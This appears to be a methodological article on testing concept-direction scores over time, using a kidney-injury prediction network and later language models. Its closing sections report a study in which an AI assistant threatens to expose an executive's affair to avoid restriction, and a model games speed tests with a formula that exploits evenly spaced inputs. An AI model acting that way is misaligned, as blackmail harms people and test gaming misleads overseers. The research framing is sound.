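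The band has to be calculated separately at every step because its width depends on how far the activation has moved. For a completely random direction in a layer with $n$ units, the projection of a change has a mean of zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of the change divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The recurrent layers of the kidney model have 200 units, so the standard deviation is about 0.7 for a change of length 10 and about 2.1 for a change of length 30. When a patient deteriorates quickly, the activation may move a long way and the scores may grow along almost every direction. The band also widens, so a score of 1.5 may be unusual after a change of length 10 but ordinary after one of length 30.

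If the groups are the same size, the band should be centered on zero, because every shuffle has an equally likely counterpart with all the labels swapped, which gives the same direction with the opposite sign. A band clearly to one side of zero therefore suggests a mistake in the shuffling or too few shuffles.

### Too many chances to leave the band

Mincu and colleagues discuss scores that leave a band of one standard deviation on either side of the average. If the null distribution is normal, a meaningless score lies above the upper edge 15.9% of the time. One such excursion is weak evidence, and a curve offers many opportunities for one. If a single step exceeds the edge with probability $q$, the chance of at least one excursion in $m$ independent steps is

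$$1 - (1-q)^m.$$

With $q = 0.159$ and ten steps, this chance is 82%. The table gives the chance for wider bands and more steps. Thirty steps could represent ten steps in each of three layers, if the layers were independent too.

| Upper edge of the band | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 21% | 50% | 90% |
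| 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 13% |

Real steps are not independent, because two difference scores one hour apart, each with a 24-hour lag, share 23 hours of change and so tend to leave the band together. A 100-hour stay yields 76 such scores but only four non-overlapping windows. Even counting only those four, a meaningless direction would rise above the one-standard-deviation edge in half of all stays. The figure for all 76 scores must be at least as high, because they include those four.

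Widening the band to two standard deviations helps, but it assumes a normal distribution. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that directions learned from shuffled labels in image networks do not follow one. Setting the edges at percentiles of the shuffled scores avoids this assumption, but testing many steps is still a problem because a score has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile at each step.

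### Comparing the largest scores

The most direct remedy is to give the permuted-label directions as many chances to produce a high score as the real direction has. If an analyst would point to the highest peak anywhere on the real direction's curve, that peak should be compared with the highest peak on each permuted-label direction's curve.

1. Learn the concept direction in every layer from the real labels, and score the patient at every step.
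2. Divide each score by the standard deviation of that direction's scores in patients without the event, so that a layer with large numbers doesn't dominate.
3. Record the largest value over all steps and layers.
4. Shuffle the labels by admission, using the same shuffled labels in every layer, and repeat the first three steps with the new directions.
5. After 1,000 shuffles, count how many of their largest values reach the observed one.

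If 30 of the 1,000 shuffled maxima reach the observed peak, then $p = 31/1{,}001 = 0.031$. A meaningless direction would show a peak this high somewhere on the curve about 3% of the time. The plot can also show the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima as a line in place of the band. A meaningless direction would cross this line at any step in any layer in only 5% of cases.

The test needs no assumption about how the steps depend on each other, because the shuffled curves come from the same patient and have the same overlapping windows. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, ignores this dependence. FieldTrip's *Parametric and non-parametric statistics on event-related fields*, a tutorial for software that analyzes brain recordings, points out that this raises the risk of missing real differences. With 76 steps in each of three layers,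 there are 228 tests, and the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.00022. The smallest possible p-value with 1,000 shuffles is 0.001, so no result could pass without at least 4,559 shuffles. Pfau and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction and note that the number of shuffles has to grow in proportion to the number of layers.

A thousand shuffles are enough for the maximum test, although the p-value is approximate. If the true value is 0.03, the estimate has a standard error of 0.005 with 1,000 shuffles and 0.002 with 10,000. Eelbrain's *Permutation statistics*, a guide to another program for brain recordings, recommends 10,000 for precise p-values. Each shuffle requires training a classifier in every layer, but the analyst can often stop early. For example, if 50 of 1,000 planned shuffles have already reached the observed maximum, the remaining shuffles can't bring the p-value below 0.05.

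The maximum has to cover everything the analyst tried. If the analyst compares lags of 6, 12 and 24 hours and shows the most impressive curve, each shuffle must also include all three lags. The same applies to choosing among patients. Among 100 patients whose scores mean nothing, about five will have a p-value below 0.05, so a figure that shows only those five would be misleading. When the claim is about patients in general, the analyst can average their curves and apply the test to the average.

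### Long, modest rises

The maximum test works well for a sharp peak, but an early warning may look different, with scores that stay moderately high for hours and never reach an extreme value. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, explain that researchers using a permutation test can choose a quantity that suits the expected effect and still solve the problem of many comparisons. Cluster-based tests, which their paper helped to establish in brain research, use the size of a whole run of high values.

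An analyst sets a threshold, such as 2 on the standardized scale, and finds every unbroken run of steps above it, called a cluster. A cluster's mass is the sum of its scores. If six successive scores are 0.8, 2.3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.1, the middle four form a cluster with a mass of 9.4. The analyst records the largest mass on the curve, does the same for each permuted-label direction, and calculates the p-value as before. If the line from the maximum test were at 3.1, none of the six scores would cross it, but the cluster's mass could still be larger than almost any that the shuffled labels produce.

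This gain in sensitivity makes the result less specific. A significant cluster shows that the curve contains more sustained elevation than chance would produce, but not that the elevation began at the cluster's first step. In the example, the cluster starts at the second score if the threshold is 2 and at the third if it is 2.35. Random fluctuation can also move the cluster's edges. The test keeps the rate of false findings at 5% when no step has a real effect, but if any step does, it doesn't guarantee that rate for individual steps at the cluster's edge.

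A lag makes the date even less precise. If the activation jumps at hour 40 and stays there, a difference score with a 24-hour lag remains high until hour 63, so the length of the cluster depends as much on the lag as on the patient. A significant cluster that begins 31 hours before the injury does not establish that infection became detectable then. Measuring lead time requires an alarm threshold fixed in advance.

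### Random groups as a baseline

Researchers have also built null distributions from random groups of examples instead of shuffled labels. Kim and colleagues did this for their TCAV score, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept. The score is the share of inputs in a class, such as pictures of zebras, for which a small movement along the concept direction raises the network's output for that class. They expected a meaningless direction to score 0.5. To test a concept, they typically learned its direction 500 times, each time with a new batch of random control images, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

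*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a later form of the test in which the baseline comes from data. Researchers learn directions that separate one random set of images from another, then compare the TCAV scores of these directions with the concept's scores. The baseline is often very close to 0.5, but the comparison remains fair when it is not.

With enough repeated runs, almost any direction can pass a t-test. The test treats the 500 runs as independent evidence, but they all use the same concept images. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error after 500 runs is 0.0045, so an average of 0.51 is significantly different from 0.5 at the 0.05 level.

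Pfau and colleagues tested how much this matters with two pairings in which they expected no influence, colors for the class "apron" and textures for the class "great white shark". With the t-test, every one of these concepts was significant, even after a Bonferroni correction, so the test filtered out none of them. With their own test, which builds the null distribution from shuffled labels, 5% of the color tests and 13% of the texture tests were significant before correction, and none were afterward. According to them, the t-test fails because it underestimates how much null scores vary. Their evidence depends on the assumption that the network ignores color in aprons and texture in sharks. They chose these pairings because they seemed unrelated.

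Random directions have also been a visual baseline for sequences. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish registers of jobs, income and hospital visits, and used it to predict who would die within four years. They learned directions for labels such as "managerial position" and "mental diagnosis", and plotted the model's sensitivity to each against a band from random concept directions. Moving a person's representation towards a managerial position or a high income shifted the prediction towards survival, while moving the representation towards a mental diagnosis or being male shifted the prediction towards death.

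Life2vec condenses a whole life into one vector, so Savcisens and colleagues had only one value per label to compare with the band, rather than a curve with dozens of steps. This makes the risk of a value falling outside the band by chance much smaller, although the risk still grows with the number of labels.

### When the null directions are too quiet

Activations usually vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others. A classifier trained on shuffled labels tends to find one of the low-variance directions, so the directions it learns are not a random sample of all directions. Everyday changes in a patient produce only small scores along these directions, which makes the resulting band narrow. A concept direction's scores can then leave the band simply because activations vary more along that direction.

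The effect comes from how classifiers correct for variation. Shuffled labels still leave a small accidental difference between the group means, and this difference tends to be largest along the directions where activations vary most. A classifier with a light penalty on its weights gives these directions less weight, which more than offsets the larger difference.

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated components, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Chance differences between the group means are typically in the same 10 to 1 ratio. The classifier divides each difference by that component's variance, 100 or 1, giving weights in the ratio 0.1 to 1. A typical permuted-label direction is therefore (0.1, 0.995). Activations have a standard deviation of only 1.4 along this direction, compared with 6.1 along a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary fluctuations along the concept direction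 would be more than four times as large as the band implies, even if they had nothing to do with the concept.

If the analyst uses mean differences instead of classifier weights, the band is too wide rather than too narrow and may hide a real rise. The typical permuted-label direction is then (0.995, 0.1), and its scores have a standard deviation of almost 10. Dividing each direction's scores by their standard deviation in event-free patients, as in the maximum test, corrects for both distortions. A raw band like the one Mincu and colleagues drew lacks this correction.

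Even after that correction, a direction learned from shuffled labels does not represent any particular concept, whereas the representations of patients who become seriously ill may move along many meaningful directions at once. A useful second null is therefore the direction of an unrelated concept that the network does encode. For infection, this might be a broken hip or admission after planned surgery. The analyst learns this direction from real labels, with the same window, matching and type of classifier, and scores the same patients. If the infection and broken-hip scores both rise before a kidney injury, the rise probably reflects a general change in the patient or in the amount of care, rather than infection specifically.

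One unrelated concept gives a comparison but not a p-value. With 19 of them, an infection peak higher than all the others has $p = 1/20 = 0.05$, provided that the infection direction would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking if it had no special connection to the event. The analyst should choose the concepts carefully, because most conditions in intensive care are related to each other. The analyst should also check each unrelated direction's cosine similarity with the infection direction, because if the two are nearly parallel, their scores will rise together whatever the cause.

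### Specificity and timing

A peak that no null direction reaches shows that one patient's activation moved unusually far along the concept direction. Such peaks could be just as common in patients whose kidneys stay healthy, or at any point in a stay. Shuffling the concept labels can't rule out either possibility, because it changes the direction but not which patients have events or when. To test the link with the event, the analyst has to keep the direction fixed and shuffle the events, using patients whose data weren't used to learn the direction.

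To test whether the rise is specific to patients with an event, the analyst shuffles the labels that mark which patients had one. Event-free patients have no onset, so each needs a reference hour, ideally at the same time since admission as the onset in a matched patient. The analyst takes each patient's highest score in the 48 hours before the onset or reference hour, averages these scores within each group, and subtracts the event-free average from the event average. The analyst then randomly swaps the "event" and "no event" labels within matched pairs, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, $p = 13/1{,}001 = 0.013$.

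To test timing, the analyst uses a different shuffle, exchanging onset times among the patients who had an event. Patient A might receive patient B's onset hour, for example, but each patient's stay must be long enough to include the assigned hour. For each shuffle, the analyst averages the scores over the 48 hours before the assigned onsets. If the real onsets give a higher average than nearly all the shuffled ones, the rise is tied to the timing of each patient's own event. A score that only rises with time in hospital will not pass this test, because the shuffled onsets fall at the same hours overall as the real ones.

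Each patient's curve has to stay intact during these exchanges. Shuffling its hours would remove the similarity between neighboring scores and make the null distribution too narrow, just as shuffling hours instead of admissions does. Some exchanged onsets will fall after the patient's true onset, so the 48 hours before them may include high scores from the injury itself. This makes the test stricter, and a score that rises only once the kidneys have failed will not pass it.

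## What the scores showed before acute kidney injury

Mincu and colleagues tracked difference scores for the two artificial concepts and for kidney injury, NSAIDs and antibiotics. They used directions learned with the every-step strategy. The lag was 25 steps for the artificial series and 24 hours for the patients.

### The artificial series

The researchers aligned many series so that every change point fell at step 50, then averaged their scores. In the third layer, the average score is negative while the concept is absent and turns sharply positive at step 50, when the concept appears.

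It should not stay positive, however. Suppose the projection of the activation onto the concept direction is −2 whenever the concept is absent and 3 whenever it is present, and that it switches at once at step 50. With a lag of 25, the scores would be:

| Step | Subtracted step | Level score | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | −2 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| 74 | 49 | 3 | 5 |
| 75 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
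| 90 | 65 | 3 | 0 |

The level score stays high for as long as the concept is present, while the difference score stays high for exactly the length of the lag. From step 75 onward, both activations come from after the change, so the difference score drops to zero even though the concept is still present. Mincu and colleagues describe the jump at step 50 but not a later drop. They do note in their discussion that the score "saturates" if the concept's presence or absence doesn't vary over the lag, which is consistent with the drop if they mean that the score goes flat.

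The negative scores before step 50 are harder to explain. In the idealized case, the difference score is zero until the change. It can be negative only if the activation keeps moving away from the concept, perhaps because the network starts each series with an empty memory and accumulates evidence that the concept is absent as it processes more noise.

The score's scaling may exaggerate such a drift. Read literally, the formula that Mincu and colleagues give for their score also divides the change in activation by its own length, which makes the score a cosine between −1 and 1. A change of length 0.5 that moves 0.2 units away from the concept then scores −0.4, while a change of length 10 that moves 4 units towards it scores 0.4. The two scores have the same magnitude, although the second movement is twenty times as large.

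A curve that stayed negative while a concept was absent and positive while it was present would look more like a level score than a difference score. Anyone who reuses the method can check which score the curve matches by plotting both on artificial data.

Because the difference score returns to zero one lag after a change, a score of zero can mean either that a patient has no infection or that the patient has one that hasn't changed since yesterday. A patient who is recovering but still ill may have a negative score.

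### Kidney injury

Mincu and colleagues compared new patients' average scores for the kidney-injury concept at the hour of stage 2 injury and 48 hours earlier, which is how far ahead the network predicts. For controls, the later point was a random hour without injury. The scores were higher in patients with an injury than in controls, and they rose from the earlier point to the later one. A figure shows the averages with their standard deviations, but the text gives no values and no significance test for the difference.

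With a 24-hour lag, the earlier score is the change in activation from 72 to 48 hours before the injury, and the later score is the change over the last 24 hours. Neither covers the period from 48 to 24 hours before the injury, where one would look for an early warning.

The later score also comes too late to be a warning, because it uses the activation from the hour in which a laboratory value met the criteria for stage 2. Serum creatinine is one of the network's inputs, so the activation could have stayed the same for 23 hours and changed only when the result arrived, and the average would still be high. Scores at 12 or 6 hours before the injury would have shown whether this happened.

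The best evidence of an early rise comes from one patient, whose scores were plotted hour by hour for all three layers. The scores start to rise around hour 30, about 48 hours before the stage 2 injury, which puts the injury near hour 78.

If the curve starts at admission, the first score with a full 24-hour lag falls at hour 24, which leaves only six hours of baseline for judging whether the rise at hour 30 is unusual. The score at hour 30 subtracts the activation from hour 6, when the network had received little data about the patient. Part of the rise could therefore reflect the information that accumulates in any patient's first day or two in hospital. Plotting the scores of a matched patient without an injury over the same hours since admission would help to separate this effect from one related to the injury.

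The 48-hour lead time is measured back from stage 2. Kidney injury often passes through stage 1 first, so the lead time before the first detectable injury may have been shorter.

Mincu and colleagues observe that the scores seem to reflect the model's predicted risk. This is unsurprising, because training pushes the network to raise its risk estimate 48 hours before an injury, and this concept is circular by design. A doctor who can already see the risk estimate gains time from the concept score only if the score rises first, and Mincu and colleagues did not test whether it does.

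### NSAIDs

For NSAIDs, the text compares scores at the hour the drug was given with scores two hours before the kidney injury. The figure caption instead lists 48 hours before the injury and the time of stage 2 injury, which are the time points used for the kidney-injury concept. The caption may have been carried over from that concept's figure, since the NSAID groups include injuries of any stage.

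In patients who received an NSAID, the average score was higher just before the injury than when they got the drug. Mincu and colleagues call the difference small, and control patients had similar scores close to their own injuries. The direction was meant to separate injuries that follow an NSAID from other injuries, so the similar scores are a problem for the concept. The rise probably has more to do with the approaching injury than with the drug.

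The difference score may also have been the wrong measure. If an NSAID shifts the activation within a few hours and the injury follows three days later, the shift is present both just before the injury and 24 hours earlier, so the subtraction removes it. The two groups would then have similar difference scores even if the direction captured the drug's effect perfectly, though a level score could still distinguish them.

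The individual curves look more convincing than the averages. In one patient whose injury the model predicted correctly, the score rises after the drug and leaves the one-standard-deviation null band in all three layers. The supplement shows other patients with correct predictions and rising scores. When the model predicted no injury, the score stays flat or goes negative.

Another patient received an NSAID around hour 40. The concept score and the model's risk estimate both rose at that time, but no injury followed. In all these examples, the score moves with the model's prediction whether or not the prediction is correct, so an alarm based on the score would have repeated the model's false alarm for this patient.

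The patient had received an NSAID, so the rise in the concept score could have been correct even though the model's injury prediction was wrong. A doctor who saw both curves might still have connected the alarm with the painkiller and reviewed the prescription. How often this would help depends on how many patients on NSAIDs show the same rise and stay healthy, and we can't learn that from a single case.

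### Antibiotics

The antibiotics direction is weak, with a held-out accuracy of 61 to 65% and an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73. The average score was again higher at the time of the kidney injury than when the patients received the antibiotic.

The timing is clearest in one patient's curve. When this patient received an antibiotic, the model's predicted risk was low and the score did not rise. It rose later, closer to the kidney injury. If the direction merely registered the antibiotic entry in the record, the score should have jumped when the drug was given. Mincu and colleagues conclude that the scores do not act as "feature detectors".

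This is good evidence against the simplest objection to the method, at least for this patient. The NSAID patient with the false alarm supports the objection, because that patient's score did rise when the drug was given. The conclusion may therefore hold for only some concepts or patients.

Even where this pattern holds, it doesn't show that the score tracks infection. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics because they already see signs of infection, so an infection score should rise around or shortly before the prescription. A rise that comes only near the kidney injury better fits a patient who is getting worse, whether from the infection or something else. The training window makes this explanation more likely, because the direction came from the last 24 hours before the injury, when many patients are deteriorating. A direction learned from the hours around the first antibiotic dose might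 have produced a different curve.

In the supplement's further examples, the score rises in some layers but not in others. Mincu and colleagues planned to review each patient's records and notes to find out how sensitive the method is. Without that review, a flat score in a layer could mean that the layer doesn't represent infection, or that the patient had no infection and received the drug as a precaution.

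### What kind of evidence this is

The hospital results consist of group averages at two time points and curves for a small number of patients. The averages cover many patients but show almost nothing about timing. Only the curves show timing, and Mincu and colleagues do not explain how they chose those patients, so they may not be typical.

There was no alarm threshold, so we don't know how many injuries the score would have caught or how many false alarms it would have raised. One patient's score rose 48 hours before the injury, but without a distribution of lead times, we can't tell whether that lead was typical or the longest in the dataset. No analysis compares the timing of the concept score with that of the model's own risk estimate, so the score may only repeat a warning that the model already gives.

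Mincu and colleagues suggest that the score may work better in settings with alerts, because it goes flat when a concept stops changing. A doctor would consult it when the predicted risk crosses a threshold. The score would then help explain an alert the model had already raised, and any advance warning would come from the model's risk prediction. They do not claim to have built a warning system. A clinician assessed their concepts and results, but they call for more rigorous studies of whether such explanations help doctors choose the right action and improve patient outcomes.

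### Later work on clinical recordings

No later study appears to have tracked difference scores over time in health records, electrocardiograms (ECGs) or EEGs, although the literature is scattered and one could easily go unnoticed. Researchers have applied concept directions to all three kinds of data or developed related methods for them, but mostly to learn which concepts influence a model's output, not when a concept appears.

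Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, studied a network that classifies 60-second stretches of EEG by whether they contain a seizure. They learned directions for several patterns that specialists mark in EEGs, and calculated each one's TCAV score for the output "seizure". Two kinds of repeating discharge linked to epilepsy had high scores in nearly all of the five layers they tested. The network recognizes seizures that are already in the recording, although the paper describes the application as seizure prediction. Each concept gets one score per layer, averaged over many recordings, so the results don't show how scores change before a seizure. Brenner and colleagues also report one score per concept and layer, for a network that separates normal from abnormal EEGs.

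The ECG study by Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, comes closer to addressing timing. They trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 10-second windows from 84 recordings of about a day each. One of their concepts was how close a window is to a change of rhythm. A direction for this concept could in principle warn that the rhythm is about to change. But the concept includes windows after a change as well as before it, and they did not plot scores through the day.

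The most important result is that a concept's effect on the output could reverse when the network was retrained. The researchers trained the same network five times from different random starting points and tested whether movement along each concept direction raised or lowered the output for atrial fibrillation. They tested three concepts at three depths, and in four of the nine cases the effect was significantly positive in some copies of the network and significantly negative in others. For closeness to a rhythm change, the effect in the earliest layer tested was positive in two copies and negative in three.

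Jennah and colleagues count three of the nine cases as replicated, but only two meet their rule, which requires a significant effect in the same direction in all five copies. In the third case, the effect was not significant in the original network.

These reversals affect conceptual sensitivity, and a presence score could be more stable. But all the hospital curves come from one kidney model, so it is unknown whether a retrained copy would show the same rise in the same patient.

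Other work uses an algorithm to find the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to 48-hour intensive-care episodes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The system learns 1,280 patterns, each with a list of the clinical variables involved and up to four time windows that mark when it is active in a given patient.

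A language model wrote a clinical label for each pattern, and four clinicians rated a sample of 30 labels, giving average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. The time windows made the patterns easier to read, but removing them hardly changed how well the patterns accounted for the model's predictions. The model predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. None of these outcomes has an onset within the episode, so a curve showing when a pattern is active during the 48 hours can't be used to measure a lead time.

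Patterns found this way may also be unstable. When Yeo and colleagues retrained their whole system, matching patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports that only 21% of patterns reappeared when training started from a different random point, and advises readers to treat individual patterns as illustrations.

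That study also shows that the choice of hours can change the result. Simple classifiers using the full records predicted death better from the learned patterns than from the original activations. When the records were cut off early enough to exclude information that gives away the outcome, the original activations did as well or better in every setting. On MIMIC-IV, for example, the AUROC was 0.914 for the activations and 0.836 for the patterns. The kidney scores taken at the hour of injury may also reflect information that gives away the outcome.

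Work on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, follows stricter rules on timing, though it doesn't use concept directions. Every hour, the model in *SepsisLens* (2026) estimates how likely sepsis is within the next 3, 6 and 12 hours, using only the record up to that point. Its training data exclude the hour of onset and everything after it. The evaluation measures how many cases the model catches, how early it warns and how often its warnings are false.

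## Tracking concept directions inside language models

Researchers can calculate level and difference scores for a language model with the same formulas they use for hourly hospital records. They can do this at each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, or at each conversation turn, which is a complete message from the user or the model. But the scores mean something different, because a transformer does not store the past in the way the recurrent kidney model does.

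### Many stored vectors instead of one running state

The recurrent kidney model can draw on earlier hours only through the activations it carries forward from the previous step. A transformer instead keeps vectors from every earlier token and combines them afresh at each new one, a computation known as attention. In simplified form, an attention layer adds this sum to the activation at token $t$:

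$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, c_s.$$

Here $c_s$ is a vector computed from the activation at token $s$, and the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ add up to 1. The layer calculates new weights for every token, so an early passage can have almost no weight for a hundred tokens and then a large one when it becomes relevant.

Suppose a story begins with a terrified woman and then describes the weather for a hundred tokens. The activations on the weather tokens don't have to encode her fear, since attention can retrieve it when the word "she" next appears. A fear score near zero during the weather therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information. In a recurrent network, the same score would be better evidence that the information was lost, or at least no longer encoded along the fear direction.

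### How Anthropic made 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tracked concept directions token by token in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and made a direction for each in four steps.

1. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The instructions prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, thoughts and circumstances.
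2. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across the emotion's 1,200 stories.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues.

If $\bar a_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, the last two steps are

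$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar a_j, \qquad v'_e = v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k.$$

The vectors $p_k$ are the leading principal components of the activations on the neutral text. They are perpendicular unit vectors, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Sofroniew and colleagues used enough of them to account for half the variance.

The subtraction in step 3 cancels whatever all the stories have in common, including that they are about someone with feelings. The control group for "desperate" is therefore the other emotions, not neutral text. Because the direction is a mean difference, it can pick up ordinary fluctuations in the activations, and step 4 removes some of these. Sofroniew and colleagues report that step 4 reduced the noise from token to token, but that their qualitative findings also hold without it.

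To check that the scores follow meaning and not just vocabulary, the researchers changed only a number in a prompt. In one example, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg raised the score for "terrified" in late layers, although the prompt contained no words expressing fear. Most of the researchers' other results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

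### Scores that follow the current phrase

The emotion scores are local. They reflect the emotion most relevant to the current phrase or the words about to follow, and they do not stay high for as long as a character is meant to feel that emotion.

In one test, eight users expressed feelings that called for a different tone in the reply. Scores at the end of the user's message were only weakly correlated with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply ($r = 0.11$). Scores at the colon predicted those in the first 20 tokens of the reply better than scores at the end of the user's message did ($r = 0.87$ against 0.59). The score at a single token can therefore partly predict the tone of the reply, but only just before the reply begins.

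Context does carry over to some extent. When a user's marriage had been "really good" instead of "really hard", the "happy" score in late layers stayed slightly higher through an identical passage about an anniversary party. In sentences about two people with different feelings, each person's emotion reappeared in the later layers when the text mentioned that person again. This is consistent with attention retrieving the emotion when needed.

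Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a lasting emotional state. They used dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but hid it, talked about something neutral or discussed other people, and trained a classifier to identify that emotion throughout the dialogue. The classifier was correct in 39 to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and even the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a nonlinear form or in the stored vectors that attention uses.

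The model also represents the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion along nearly perpendicular directions. The vectors from the stories are closer to the current speaker's direction, so an analyst who wants to follow a user's distress while the model is replying would need the other speaker's direction.

### What locality means for subtraction

Subtracting the activation at one token from the activation at another mostly measures the difference between the phrases around them. If the first token falls in a panicked sentence and the second in a list of times, the "desperate" score drops, even if the situation has worsened. The kidney model's difference scores compared two summaries of a patient's stay, so they were less prone to this problem.

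Averaging scores over many tokens makes a sustained change easier to detect. Suppose an emotion raises the score by 0.5 throughout a reply, and the wording makes the score vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the scores of one token in the reply and one before it has a standard deviation of 1.41, almost three times the rise. Averaging over 50 independent tokens on each side reduces this to 0.20. But neighboring tokens tend to have similar scores. With an average correlation of 0.1, averaging 50 tokens reduces the noise only as much as averaging about 8.5 independent ones, and the standard deviation is 0.49, about the same size as the rise.

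Because projection is linear, it makes no difference whether an analyst averages the activations first or the scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} v \cdot a_t = v \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\right).$$

This does not hold for cosine similarity, which divides by the length of each activation. Averaging also hides short events. A spike of 3 that lasts 10 tokens raises the average of a 300-token reply by only 0.1.

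Another solution is to subtract activations at tokens that play the same role, such as the colon before each reply. The token is then the same on both sides of the subtraction, so more of the difference comes from the context.

### The "desperate" score before blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues plotted level scores over the course of a test in which an AI assistant called Alex has access to a company's email. The emails show that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, is about to restrict Alex's access and that he is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test and never resorted to blackmail.

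The "desperate" score stays at its baseline through the system prompt and the first emails. It rises moderately when a colleague mentions seeing Kyle with another woman, then sharply when Kyle begs her to keep quiet. It rises again at the news that the restrictions will start in less than two hours. The score remains elevated while the model writes its reasoning, is high when it decides to threaten Kyle, and falls afterward in a reply to praise from the chief executive.

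The score thus rises well before the decision, but part of the early rise comes from Kyle's panicked email, which would probably raise the score in any model that read it. The figures show scores as colors on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is the 99th percentile of magnitude across the emotion vectors in that transcript. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the rise in words but do not give its height or the number of tokens between it and the decision.

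They also compared six versions of the scenario, with 50 runs of each. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" scores and lower "calm" scores, both in the prompt and at the colon before the reply. All 50 runs of a version have the same text and scores up to that point, so these early scores can help predict which versions are riskier, but not which runs will end in blackmail. The comparison between versions also rests on just six prompts. Scores averaged over each reply differ between runs, but the average includes the words of the blackmail itself.

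### Failed tests and a shortcut

The second transcript concerns reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but defeats its purpose. The model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers fast enough to pass a set of tests. Python's built-in function was about five times too slow for the longest list. But the numbers in every test list happened to be evenly spaced, so a formula could give each total without adding up the list.

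The "desperate" score is low and stable while the model reads the task and tries the built-in function. It rises after the first failed test, spikes during the second attempt, and stays high after that attempt fails too. The largest shift comes when the model considers checking for regular lists and using the formula. The score drops when the tests pass, rises partway back as the model checks its work, and then drops again.

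The rise here concerns the model's own task, which makes it more relevant than Kyle's panic. But it follows failures that are visible in the transcript, so a program that counted failed tests might have warned just as early.

Sofroniew and colleagues found many of their shorter examples by ranking transcripts from over 6,000 test scenarios by average score and reading the top fifty for each emotion. In one, the "desperate" score rises when the model writes that it has already used 501,000 tokens. These examples illustrate what a high score can look like, but can't be used to estimate how often high scores occur when nothing goes wrong. The main text reports no comparison with directions learned from shuffled emotion labels. Such a comparison could be made by shuffling the labels among stories on the same topic.

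### What steering did to the two behaviors

To test whether the vectors influence behavior, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of a vector to its activations. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as the average activation in that layer. The table gives the rate of blackmail in a scenario where Alex faces replacement and the rate of reward hacking on the list task.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
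|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to 10% as "calm" increased over the same range.

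Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so these effects do not come from negative emotion in general. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it. At high strengths, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The graders did not count revealing the affair as blackmail, so the blackmail rate can fall even when the model does something at least as bad.

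When steering towards "desperate" led to reward hacking, the text showed no clear sign of emotion. A score might therefore detect something a reader would miss. But the researchers had added the vector themselves, and the wording of the highest-scoring unsteered transcript did show signs of difficulty. Steering provides strong evidence that the direction influences both behaviors, but it does not show how large a natural rise has to be before the risk increases, or how long before the act such a rise occurs.

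### The Assistant Axis and averages over turns

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a slower change, in which a chat model moves away from the helpful character its developers train it to play, usually called the Assistant. They studied when this happens in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

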